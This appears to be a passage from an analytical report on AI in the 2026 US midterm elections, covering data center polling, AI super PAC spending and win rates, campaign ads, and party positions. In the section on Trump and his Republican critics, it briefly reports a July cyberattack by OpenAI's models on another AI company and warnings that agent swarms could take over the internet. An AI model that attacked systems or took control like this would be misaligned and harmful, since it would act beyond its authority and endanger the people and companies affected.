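That leaves the 40 percent who opposed data centers anywhere in the country. In an October poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), national opposition was higher, at about two-thirds, and 57 percent called AI bad for society. Fear of AI could explain more of this opposition, because noise and traffic don't bother people who live far away. But those people might still object because of national electricity prices, the environment or tax breaks.

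People may also judge data centers by their feelings about AI because they know little else about them. In CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026), a June poll, few people said they knew a lot about data centers, though most expected them to harm the environment and local resources. Most people have heard that data centers are for AI, and those who have never seen one may base their impression on that.

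In focus groups described by the pollster Brent Buchanan, participants worried about spying and complained that "nobody actually works" in data centers. When told that data centers also run GPS navigation and Netflix, they replied that those already seemed to be working fine and asked why anyone should build more data centers. They sound suspicious of the industry and unconvinced that they need its product. Buchanan didn't mention anyone who feared that AI would escape control, but the few remarks he remembers can't show how common any fear is.

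In TrueDot's survey, 15 percent chose harm from AI as their worry about data centers. This is probably the best available number, though it covers harm of every kind. If a third of those people had runaway systems in mind, in line with Quinnipiac's result, then about 5 percent of voters worried about data centers for that reason. That is a rough guess, but it would have to be far too low for loss of control to be the main reason for opposing data centers.

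A pollster could learn more by also asking opponents whether they would accept a data center if its developer promised to pay for all of its own electricity, recycle its water and build somewhere out of sight and earshot. Those who changed their minds would mostly have been worried about the building, and the rest could then explain what bothered them about AI.

### The 13 defeated Republicans

The day after the election, *Newsweek* reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were "AI boosters". If they lost because they were friendly to AI, voters punished that position far more than we would expect from the polls.

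The label comes from Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard, which rates members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the scorecard covers 537 members and draws on their votes, the bills they sponsored and their public statements. It rates them on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centers. The parties' averages were close on the first four, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

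Newsweek doesn't give the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, so the 87 percent can't show that boosters were more likely to lose. The next table uses an invented example of 60 House Republicans in close races, of whom 15 lost, including 13 boosters. It shows what the finding would mean if 30, 52 or 57 of the 60 had been boosters.

| Boosters among the 60 | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost |
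|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| 52 | 13 of 52 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 57 | 13 of 57 (23%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

*Newsweek* could have published the same headline whether there were 30, 52 or 57 boosters. With 30, supporting AI would look disastrous. With 52, it would make no difference, and with 57, the boosters would have done better than their colleagues.

The Republican average on data centers suggests that boosters were common in the party, although an average doesn't show how many members were above the cut-off. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted 256 members by attitude, using a method it calls "inherently subjective", and found strikingly partisan results. This also suggests that a high share of Republicans were boosters. Neither source separates members in close races from those in safe seats, who may have felt freer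 to praise AI.

Fifteen losers is also a small sample. If 70 percent of Republicans in close races were boosters and their scores had no effect, 13 or more of the 15 losers would still be boosters about one time in eight. At 60 percent, that would happen about 3 times in 100. So the finding would be interesting if boosters were not much more than half of the Republicans in close races.

The list of losers was also incomplete because *Newsweek* published it on the morning of November 4, before Democrats had reached their eventual total of about 255 House seats. Its Senate figure of 60 percent should be 40, because only two of the five defeated Republican senators had booster scores. *Newsweek* seems to have counted a third, Darline Graham of South Carolina, because of donations from the industry rather than a score.

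A fair test would compare boosters with other Republicans in districts that had voted about equally for Trump in 2024, because almost any Republican in a close district was in trouble in 2026. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic victory, though he notes that few people predicted one so large. The Massachusetts researchers may be right to suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry added to their losses, but a list of candidates who lost is not enough to establish it.

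Even a well-designed comparison would mostly test the politics of data centers, because the parties' scores differed on that issue. In the safety category, which comes closest to loss of control, the average Democrat and the average Republican had similar scores. Senator Husted of Ohio, one of the defeated boosters, had sponsored a bill to keep the cost of grid upgrades for data centers off household electricity bills. One of Sherrod Brown's ads accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires.

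## What did campaign money for and against AI regulation achieve?

Rival networks of AI donors spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, but there is little evidence that any of them changed many results. In their most expensive fight, a House primary in Manhattan, one supporter of AI regulation lost to another. In November's close races, the Democrats these networks backed mostly won and the Republicans mostly lost. Some donors had given partly because they disagreed about whether people could lose control of AI, but this was rarely apparent from the ads.

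### Who gave the money

Most of the campaign money for and against AI regulation went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Its main donors were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. It supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

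Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, also has one super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that its nonprofit, Public First Action, announced in June that it had raised $80 million. The AI company Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections. But a large gift for one purpose can free up other money for another, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers personally gave to the network's super PACs.

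Two smaller groups opposed candidates they considered too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI company employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together is led by Karthik Ganapathy and by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, calls both groups populist and says they see the problem as who controls AI rather than the technology itself. Someone could share this worry about companies' power without believing that an AI system might ever escape control.

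Loss of control was part of the dispute between the two big networks from the start. An August 2025 *Washington Post* report, quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, said Leading the Future aimed to quash a debate within the industry about "the risk of artificial intelligence overpowering humanity". According to Gage, Public First's supporters think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for the companies that build it.

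The two sides sound closer in public. Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of Leading the Future, said in June that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Their clearest disagreement is over state laws, which Leading the Future wants a federal law to override. When Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action in February, it said the group opposed federal efforts to freeze states' progress without adequate federal safeguards (WYSU, 2026).

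### How much they spent

Published spending totals range from $72.3 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. Gage's figure of $72.3 million comes from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI. It covers independent expenditures (money spent for or against candidates without their involvement) that AI-focused super PACs had reported by November 6. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the $250 million total, which combines AI and cryptocurrency groups. About $170 million of that came from crypto, leaving roughly $80 million for AI. White's own tracker, Tech Influence Watch, lists $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, about $7 million more than Transformer's.

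| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs, to November 6 (Transformer's tracker) |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats (White's tracker) |
| $110 million | A published total for AI groups, on an unclear basis |
| $250 million | AI super PACs plus about $170 million from crypto super PACs |

The $110 million is higher than either tracker's total. It may include money that the trackers leave out, such as spending on state elections. Leading the Future, for instance, funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

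Leading the Future's fundraising total is a poor guide to what voters saw. In April, the group and its affiliates announced that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Yet Transformer's tracker shows only $27.9 million of spending on the industry's side, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. The rest could include pledges, state races and publicity that didn't mention a candidate.

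The groups that wanted more regulation outspent their opponents, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. This doesn't fit well with the common story that the AI industry is spending money to avoid regulation, although people who work in AI provided a good part of both sums.

### Alex Bores and the 12th district of New York

When Jerrold Nadler, a Democrat, decided not to run again for his House seat in Manhattan, about eight Democrats competed to replace him. One was Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that makes developers of the most powerful AI models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future made Bores its first target.

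Sledge finds that the two big networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, or 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reaches a higher total by counting $19 million from super PACs that favor AI safety. That figure probably includes spending by allies of Public First such as You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds. In total, outside groups and donors spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

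On June 23, Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, won with 39 percent of the vote. He led Bores by about four percentage points when news organizations called the race, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

The industry's money could have caused Bores's four-point loss, since the attacks needed to persuade only 2 percent of voters to choose Lasher instead of him. But Bores's allies in the AI world spent about twice as much as the attackers did, and Lasher had other advantages. Nadler had endorsed Lasher in February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, and many voters live on the West Side, which Lasher already represented. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put in $10 million to support him. Rogelberg writes that observers expected Lasher to win.

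The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes Calvin and adds that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result. But Calvin wants AI regulation, so he has a reason to credit the backlash. Unknown candidates also often rise in the polls once they begin to advertise, and Bores had a lot of advertising. Without polls that tracked voters before and after they saw the attacks, nobody can say whether the $8.1 million hurt Bores, helped or had no effect.

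Leading the Future may have kept Bores out of Congress, but the winner, Lasher, didn't oppose regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centers. At the victory party, Lasher told the two AI companies associated with the networks, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

The primary is also almost useless as a test of whether people vote on their fear of losing control of AI, because the two front-runners had both supported the same safety law. Party loyalty couldn't decide the race, but even a voter who worried about runaway AI and studied the candidates carefully may well have chosen between them for some other reason.

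Perhaps the spending was aimed mainly at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal". Legislators who push for regulation can expect help from Public First, but also attacks from Leading the Future if they do so without the industry's input. That prospect didn't deter everyone. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate race while openly attacking AI money. Cases where legislators were deterred would be much harder to find, because a quiet decision not to sponsor a bill doesn't make the news.

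### Darline Graham and the South Carolina Senate race

Among candidates in competitive general elections, the industry spent the most on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Sataua reports that American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers, spent $4.8 million on Graham's behalf. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a total of nearly $4.1 million, and Transformer's tracker lists $3.2 million. White's figure includes money for Graham's primary runoff, so only part of the spending was aimed at beating a Democrat.

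The Democrat, a doctor named Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek, Andrews's ads portrayed Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about promoting data centers than lowering the cost of living. Andrews won 51.1 to 46.7 percent, one of the most surprising results of the night.

Opponents of the industry could easily blame Graham's defeat on the AI donations, which had also earned Graham a nickname. That explanation may be partly true, since the donations gave Andrews something to attack, and a candidate with no AI money would have been harder to tie to AI companies. Graham would have won if a little over 2 percent of voters had switched sides.

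But other Republican senators and Senate candidates lost that night with far less of this money. White's rundown lists the main sums from AI groups:

| Senate race | AI money behind the losing Republican |
|---|---|
| South Carolina | nearly $4.1 million |
| Michigan | just over $1 million |
| Maine | $810,000 |
| Iowa | $171,000 |
| Kansas | $81,000 |
| Texas | none listed |

Republicans lost Texas with no AI money listed and South Carolina with millions. If AI money had caused their defeats, Republicans with little or none of it should have done noticeably better, but these six races differ in too many other ways to prove that it wasn't the cause. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

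The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh, who works on AI issues, told *Newsweek* that the election was about "costs and corruption", and that data centers combined the two. Builders got tax breaks while voters paid higher electricity bills. This seems a fair description of the case against Graham, which had nothing to do with losing control of AI.

### Why win rates mislead

Here is how the main groups did:

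| Group | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed three Republicans in competitive general elections | All three lost |
| Public First | Backed 17 congressional candidates | 10 won |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat in the general election | All five lost |

The candidates' parties explain this pattern better than whether the money was for or against the industry. Gage names nine general-election results for the Public First network. All four of its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, the author of an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Of its five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election.

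Florida's 25th district is the clearest case because the two networks backed opposing candidates, though not the ones one might expect. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent about $260,000 supporting the Democrat, Representative Jared Moskowitz, while Public First spent about $857,000 supporting the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won by 51.5 to 46.4 percent, although Leading the Future spent less than a third as much as Public First.

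This result also complicates Gage's statement that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election it entered. Moskowitz won by about 5 points, while Aaron Flint, one of the network's three losing candidates, conceded in Montana when trailing by nearly 6. Leading the Future therefore lost either three out of three or three out of four, depending on whether Moskowitz's race counts as competitive. Another of the three, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, can count as both a success and a failure. She got $509,000 from the network in the Republican primary and won, then lost the general election to Representative Don Davis after Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her.

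The two populist groups opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Their record is often given as 11 for 11, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten were Republicans, who might all have lost without the groups' involvement. Suppose each had an 80 percent chance of losing anyway. If the races were independent, all nine would have lost about 13 percent of the time, or about 39 percent of the time if each had a 90 percent chance. The races weren't independent, because a national swing against a party hurts all its candidates at once, and this makes it more likely that all nine would lose. Such a swing can't easily explain the loss of the tenth candidate, Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, who is a Democrat.

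Safe seats distort the figures in the other direction, by making a group look better than it is. A super PAC that gives a little money to forty candidates who can't lose, and picks ten more by tossing a coin in even races, will on average end up with 45 winners out of 50. It can then advertise a 90 percent success rate without having changed a single vote. In general,

overall win rate = s × (win rate in safe seats) + (1 − s) × (win rate in competitive seats),

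where s is the share of the group's races that are safe.

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied, won mostly by backing favorites. Its spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. In White's breakdown, which covers 92 races, Fairshake backed the favorite in 74, about 80 percent, and won them all. It won 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56 percent, which is slightly better than chance. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing candidates.

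White also found that crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the losing money was crypto money spent against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, so these totals are a poor measure of how AI money did, though people sometimes read them that way. One of the three wins, in Colorado's 8th district, also belonged to the groups that want more AI regulation.

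By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general elections by late October. Donors have sensible reasons to prefer safe seats. In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and influencing it costs much less than influencing a Senate race. Giving to someone who is bound to win may also buy some goodwill. Neither purpose has much to do with changing how the public votes, so a list of winners isn't evidence of whether either worked.

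Measuring the money's effect would require predicting each candidate's result from the district's past votes and the national swing, then checking whether candidates backed by AI money beat the prediction. A 3-point win in a district the party usually wins by 10 would count as a disappointment, and a narrow loss in a district it usually loses badly would count as a success.

### What the groups said about it

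Leading the Future didn't claim victory after the election. It said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and pointed to 2028. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). His remark is more credible than the same words from a rival because OpenAI's president helped pay for the effort.

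Most of the Republicans Public First backed lost in November, and so did the candidate on whom it spent the most. The group still called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and its leader, Brad Carson, said, "We showed our might." In July it had promised $15 million to a dozen Republican members of Congress who supported "AI security and accountability", according to the Arizona Capitol Times. If it wanted to show that a Republican could safely break with the industry, the results didn't help, though the candidates' positions on AI probably didn't cause their losses.

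Guardrails Alliance said it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic". It may have partly succeeded before anyone voted. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) predicted that the industry's influence would grow, with Leading the Future holding $31 million in reserve. By October 26, the network had spent only $7.4 million on general elections and still had $34 million. It eventually spent about $10 million on them, mostly in safe seats.

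Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become. One of them, Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, thought the companies had underestimated public anger at data centers and at systems that their makers say will automate jobs and "maybe kill us all". Few other explanations of the super PACs' spending mention fear of losing control of AI, and Claypool listed it after data centers and jobs. Leading the Future may also have wanted to save its money for a year that looked better for its candidates. If it held back because it feared a backlash, public opinion affected the campaign without changing any votes.

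### What the ads said

Early in the year, NBC News noted that the AI super PACs' ads did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate in Texas. The ad called Gober a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was to technology investment to "defeat China". ArcaMax describes another ad paid for by the AI industry, which praised Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma".

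A super PAC wants its candidate to win, so it uses whatever it thinks will persuade voters, and AI was near the bottom of most voters' priorities. So even if the $372,000 won Gober the nomination, it didn't persuade anyone to support light regulation of AI. One exception was an ad in Kansas supporting Senator Roger Marshall, who lost. The ad, from a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future, promoted AI directly and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

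Candidates and parties did talk about AI, but mainly about data centers. According to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, Democrats spent $140 million on general election ads about data centers, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*). The total is more than twice what the AI super PACs spent on everything. Almost all of it went to negative ads, and when the reporters asked AdImpact for an ad that made an openly positive case for data centers, the firm couldn't find one. More than half of the money went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

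The imbalance between the parties was new. From January to August, each party spent around $22 million, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), and both complained about tax breaks and electricity bills. The two analyses don't cover quite the same races, but Democrats clearly outspent Republicans on the subject in the fall.

Many less prominent candidates also ran ads about data centers. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites an Absecon Group analysis that found more than 700 candidates running digital ads on the subject.

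Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the ads said. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, searched the captions of television and radio ads and the political ad libraries of Meta and Google from July 1 to October 30. It found what it calls "tech accountability" messages in 136 races (100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor). Democratic campaigns used them in 125 races and Republican campaigns in 28, including 17 where both did. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. For example, Mary Peltola, running for the Senate in Alaska, blamed data centers for higher bills, and an ad in North Carolina attacked Buckhout for being supported by an AI super PAC.

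The group wants Democrats to keep campaigning against Big Tech, so it has a reason to make the trend look large. Its method of counting races makes the trend look larger, because a race with one cheap online ad counts as much as one with millions of dollars of television ads. But its monitoring service misses some stations and all streaming television, so it probably overlooked some races. The number of campaigns that chose the message is good evidence that their consultants liked it. The report treats their choice as near proof that the message works, since campaigns test ads before paying for them. But campaigns also copy one another, and the operatives who spoke to the *New York Post* disagreed that the message works.

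There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many of these ads warned about loss of control or superintelligence. Tech Oversight mentions candidates who warned of AI's dangers, in a list that also includes pausing data centers, protecting children and AI systems that deny people health care, but it doesn't say how many candidates there were or which dangers they meant. Its search would also have missed any ad that warned about loss of control without using one of its terms. Those terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but the published list doesn't include "superintelligence", "out of control" or even "artificial intelligence".

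Such ads were probably rare. Reporters spent months looking for unusual ads about AI and wrote almost entirely about electricity bills, tax breaks and donors. Anyone with access to the same archive of captions could get a first count by searching it again with different words.

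## What positions have American parties and candidates taken?

Neither major American party has a clear national position on losing control of AI. President Trump calls the fear a hoax, a few politicians in both parties want to ban or closely supervise the most powerful systems, and most candidates in 2026 talked about data centers instead. In the spring, voters trusted the two parties about equally on AI. By the fall they had begun to favor the Democrats, although pollsters asked about AI in general or about data centers, not about losing control.

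### National and state platforms

National parties normally write a new platform only for presidential elections, so the latest ones date from 2024, before the incidents and warnings of 2026.

The Republican Party (2024) gave AI two sentences, between passages on cryptocurrency and space. Republicans promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and to support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". They called an order on AI safety dangerous, not AI itself. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

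The Democratic platform had seven paragraphs on AI, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024). The Democrats saw "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" in AI and wanted the AI Safety Institute, a federal body, to develop better ways of "evaluating dangerous capabilities". That phrase could refer to an AI system resisting shutdown, or equally to one helping a terrorist make a virus. *US Election* (Miller and Iyer, 2024) lists ten AI proposals from the platform. Several are about discrimination, workers' rights or government hiring, and none is about loss of control, superintelligence or a pause in AI development.

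The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for binding safety laws, complained that the Democrats relied almost entirely on voluntary guidelines. The Democrats proposed an outright ban only on using AI to impersonate people's voices. Some Democrats in Congress were more worried than their platform suggested. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of AI ending humanity was too large to ignore, because "one in a 1000 happens".

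State parties can respond faster, and the Republican Party of Texas came much closer to expressing the fear of losing control of AI than either national platform did. It drew up its *Resolution Opposing Federal Ban on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* after the House passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The resolution cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and other experts who had warned that AI, "if left unchecked, poses a profound risk to humanity itself".

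This was only one of their reasons, alongside students' privacy, the technology industry's influence and states' rights. They wanted Texas's senators to remove the ten-year ban from the bill, but didn't ask for a pause or ban of their own. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1.

A year later, at the Texas Republican convention in June 2026, a committee proposed "Regulate AI" as the last of 15 priorities for the state legislature, according to KERA News' *Texas Republicans press for local control over spread of AI data centers* (2026). The draft mentioned surveillance, but its four reforms were all about data centers. They would have to supply their own power and water, pay for the damage they caused and do without tax breaks, and cities and counties would have the final say over where companies could build them. A committee member said that at least a quarter of the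 more than 160 people who had testified were concerned about AI data centers. The committee seems to have listened to them, which would explain why the focus shifted from the earlier warning about humanity to local concerns such as water.

Colorado Democrats added their first section on AI and new technology to their platform that spring. The Colorado Democratic Party (2026) had cut the platform's word count by 40 percent, so the new section suggests that members cared about the subject. About 1,500 delegates and the platform committee approved the platform with 98.9 percent in favor, according to a committee member who posts as threatresearch (2026). The member was proudest of including the word "enshittification", which describes online services getting worse as companies squeeze more money out of their users. That complaint is about technology companies rather than loss of control, since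 people could make it about a perfectly obedient AI system.

### Trump and his Republican critics

On September 14, 2026, Trump wrote on social media that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower AI development in a long essay two days earlier. He cited a July cyberattack by OpenAI's models on another AI company and worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

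Trump compared the warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax, and said that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. If anything, calling for such regulation made their warnings sound more sincere. A better objection would be that large companies can afford to comply with rules that their smaller rivals can't.

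Trump didn't entirely deny that AI needs control. He wrote that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. It would have had little reason to do that if AI could never be dangerous, so Trump's policy was less dismissive of the danger than his posts were.

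The posts matter more for elections as a party cue. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). On September 19, Trump went further and blamed the campaign against AI on "Radical Left Dumocrats". These statements made it clear to Republicans who followed politics which side they were expected to take.

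In *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, Stan (2026) checks this accusation against a *New York Times* and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters. Sixty-one percent opposed building data centers to power AI, including 75 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans. That is far too many Republicans for the opposition to be a Democratic invention. But the survey question was about data centers, so it doesn't show how many Republicans disagreed with Trump about AI taking over the world.

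Some prominent Republicans had taken that danger seriously a year earlier. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal program that evaluates dangers, including "loss-of-control" scenarios, before releasing them. The following month Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it.

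Hawley and Bannon are populists who have long attacked big technology companies, and they may distrust the people who build AI as much as the systems themselves. But Trump was telling Republicans to ignore the danger that Hawley wanted the government to look for. Republican voters who feared losing control of AI could find someone in the party who agreed with them, but the president did not.

Other Republicans broke with Trump over who should regulate AI. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) names Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida as one of the loudest supporters of state regulation. Republicans have traditionally defended states' rights, so it is easier for them to oppose Trump on that basis than to say he is wrong about the risk of AI destroying the world.

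### Democrats who want limits and Democrats who want investment

Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat in November, had one of the strictest positions of any major candidate. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that El-Sayed wanted to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. El-Sayed also called AI the most important issue of the election, but he tied it to jobs and affordability, apparently because he thought voters needed a reason to care besides superintelligence.

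El-Sayed's victory shows that a candidate could propose banning superintelligence in a competitive state and still win. It doesn't show that the ban was popular with voters, because Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026 and El-Sayed also attacked his opponent, Mike Rogers, for benefiting from Elon Musk's political spending.

Curi lists El-Sayed with three other Democrats whose races would show how loud the "AI safety movement" might be in the next Congress. The label covers very different aims:

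| Candidate | Race | Position or record on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abdul El-Sayed | Michigan Senate | Ban superintelligence and create a federal AI agency |
| Scott Wiener | California's 11th House district | Wrote AI transparency legislation |
| Manny Rutinel | Colorado's 8th House district | Sponsored the nation's first comprehensive AI bill |
| Matt Little | Minnesota's 2nd House district | Ban data center construction nationally |

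Only El-Sayed's position is plainly about what AI systems might become. The Colorado bill was mainly about discrimination, such as when software helps decide who gets a job or a loan. A ban on data centers would slow AI development, but voters could support it just because they dislike the noise. These candidates could all vote for more regulation even if they fear different things.

Other Democrats have wanted the United States to build faster. In her 2024 convention speech, Kamala Harris promised to make sure "that America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century", as GZERO Media reports, and named AI as one of the fields the country should lead. In February 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania was still promoting data centers as a way to stay ahead of China. Trump uses the same argument against slowing down. Democrats who accept it can still want safety rules, but they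 will find it harder to support a pause that China might not join.

### How Shapiro and Abbott changed course

Shapiro and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who belong to different parties, both went from courting data centers to restricting them in little over a year. The dates come from Garekar's *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (2026), Cupp's column *Trump on wrong side of AI issue*, and KERA News.

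| When | Shapiro (Democrat, Pennsylvania) | Abbott (Republican, Texas) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Promoted a $20 billion Amazon project | Welcomed a $40 billion Google investment |
| February 2026 | Promoted new data centers | – |
| June 2026 | – | Proposed new rules for data centers |
| August 2026 | Announced binding rules for developers | Had asked for an audit of data center development |
| September 2026 | – | Paused approvals for about 1,800 projects |
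| November 2026 | Won | Lost |

In both states, the timing suggests that public opinion pushed the governors to act. Abbott announced the June proposal a day before the party convention where delegates asked for similar rules, and he requested the audit as his race tightened. In Pennsylvania, a Quinnipiac poll in July found that nearly three-quarters of voters didn't want a data center in their area, and Shapiro announced the new rules on August 18.

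Neither reversal had much to do with losing control of AI. Shapiro called the rules "the strictest guardrails in the nation", but they covered electricity costs, water use and transparency. Amodei had used the same word for measures to stop AI agents from taking over the internet. Counting politicians' calls for "guardrails" would therefore overstate concern about runaway AI, because many of those calls are about issues such as electricity.

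The usual party roles were reversed in Pennsylvania. Shapiro's Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, proposed a statewide moratorium on new data centers and called Shapiro their "biggest" cheerleader in the country. Shapiro already had a comfortable lead, so Garrity's defeat is poor evidence of how voters felt about a moratorium. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, ordered a one-year moratorium on large data centers. In Florida, the Republican candidate for governor, Byron Donalds, promised to protect families from data centers that "jack up utility rates", even though the industry's largest super PAC network had funded a group supporting him.

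Cupp saw the parties settling into different arguments against data centers, with Democrats emphasizing the environment and quality of life and Republicans emphasizing local control. Abbott's June proposal, however, left out the local control that many delegates wanted.

### What possible 2028 candidates say

Democrats who may run for president in 2028 now talk about technology much more than they did at the start of 2026. The research firm Upswing reviewed nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from 21 possible candidates, including Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg and Jon Ossoff. Mills and Curi report that mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X between January and mid-October and nearly tripled in press releases. Only jobs and the economy came up more often in the press releases.

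Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation of technology, commissioned the research, so it had a reason to look for a trend. The trend is probably real, since the increases are large, but it isn't necessarily about AI. The press releases most often mentioned data centers and bans on phones in schools, and a governor can support a phone ban without taking a position on superintelligence.

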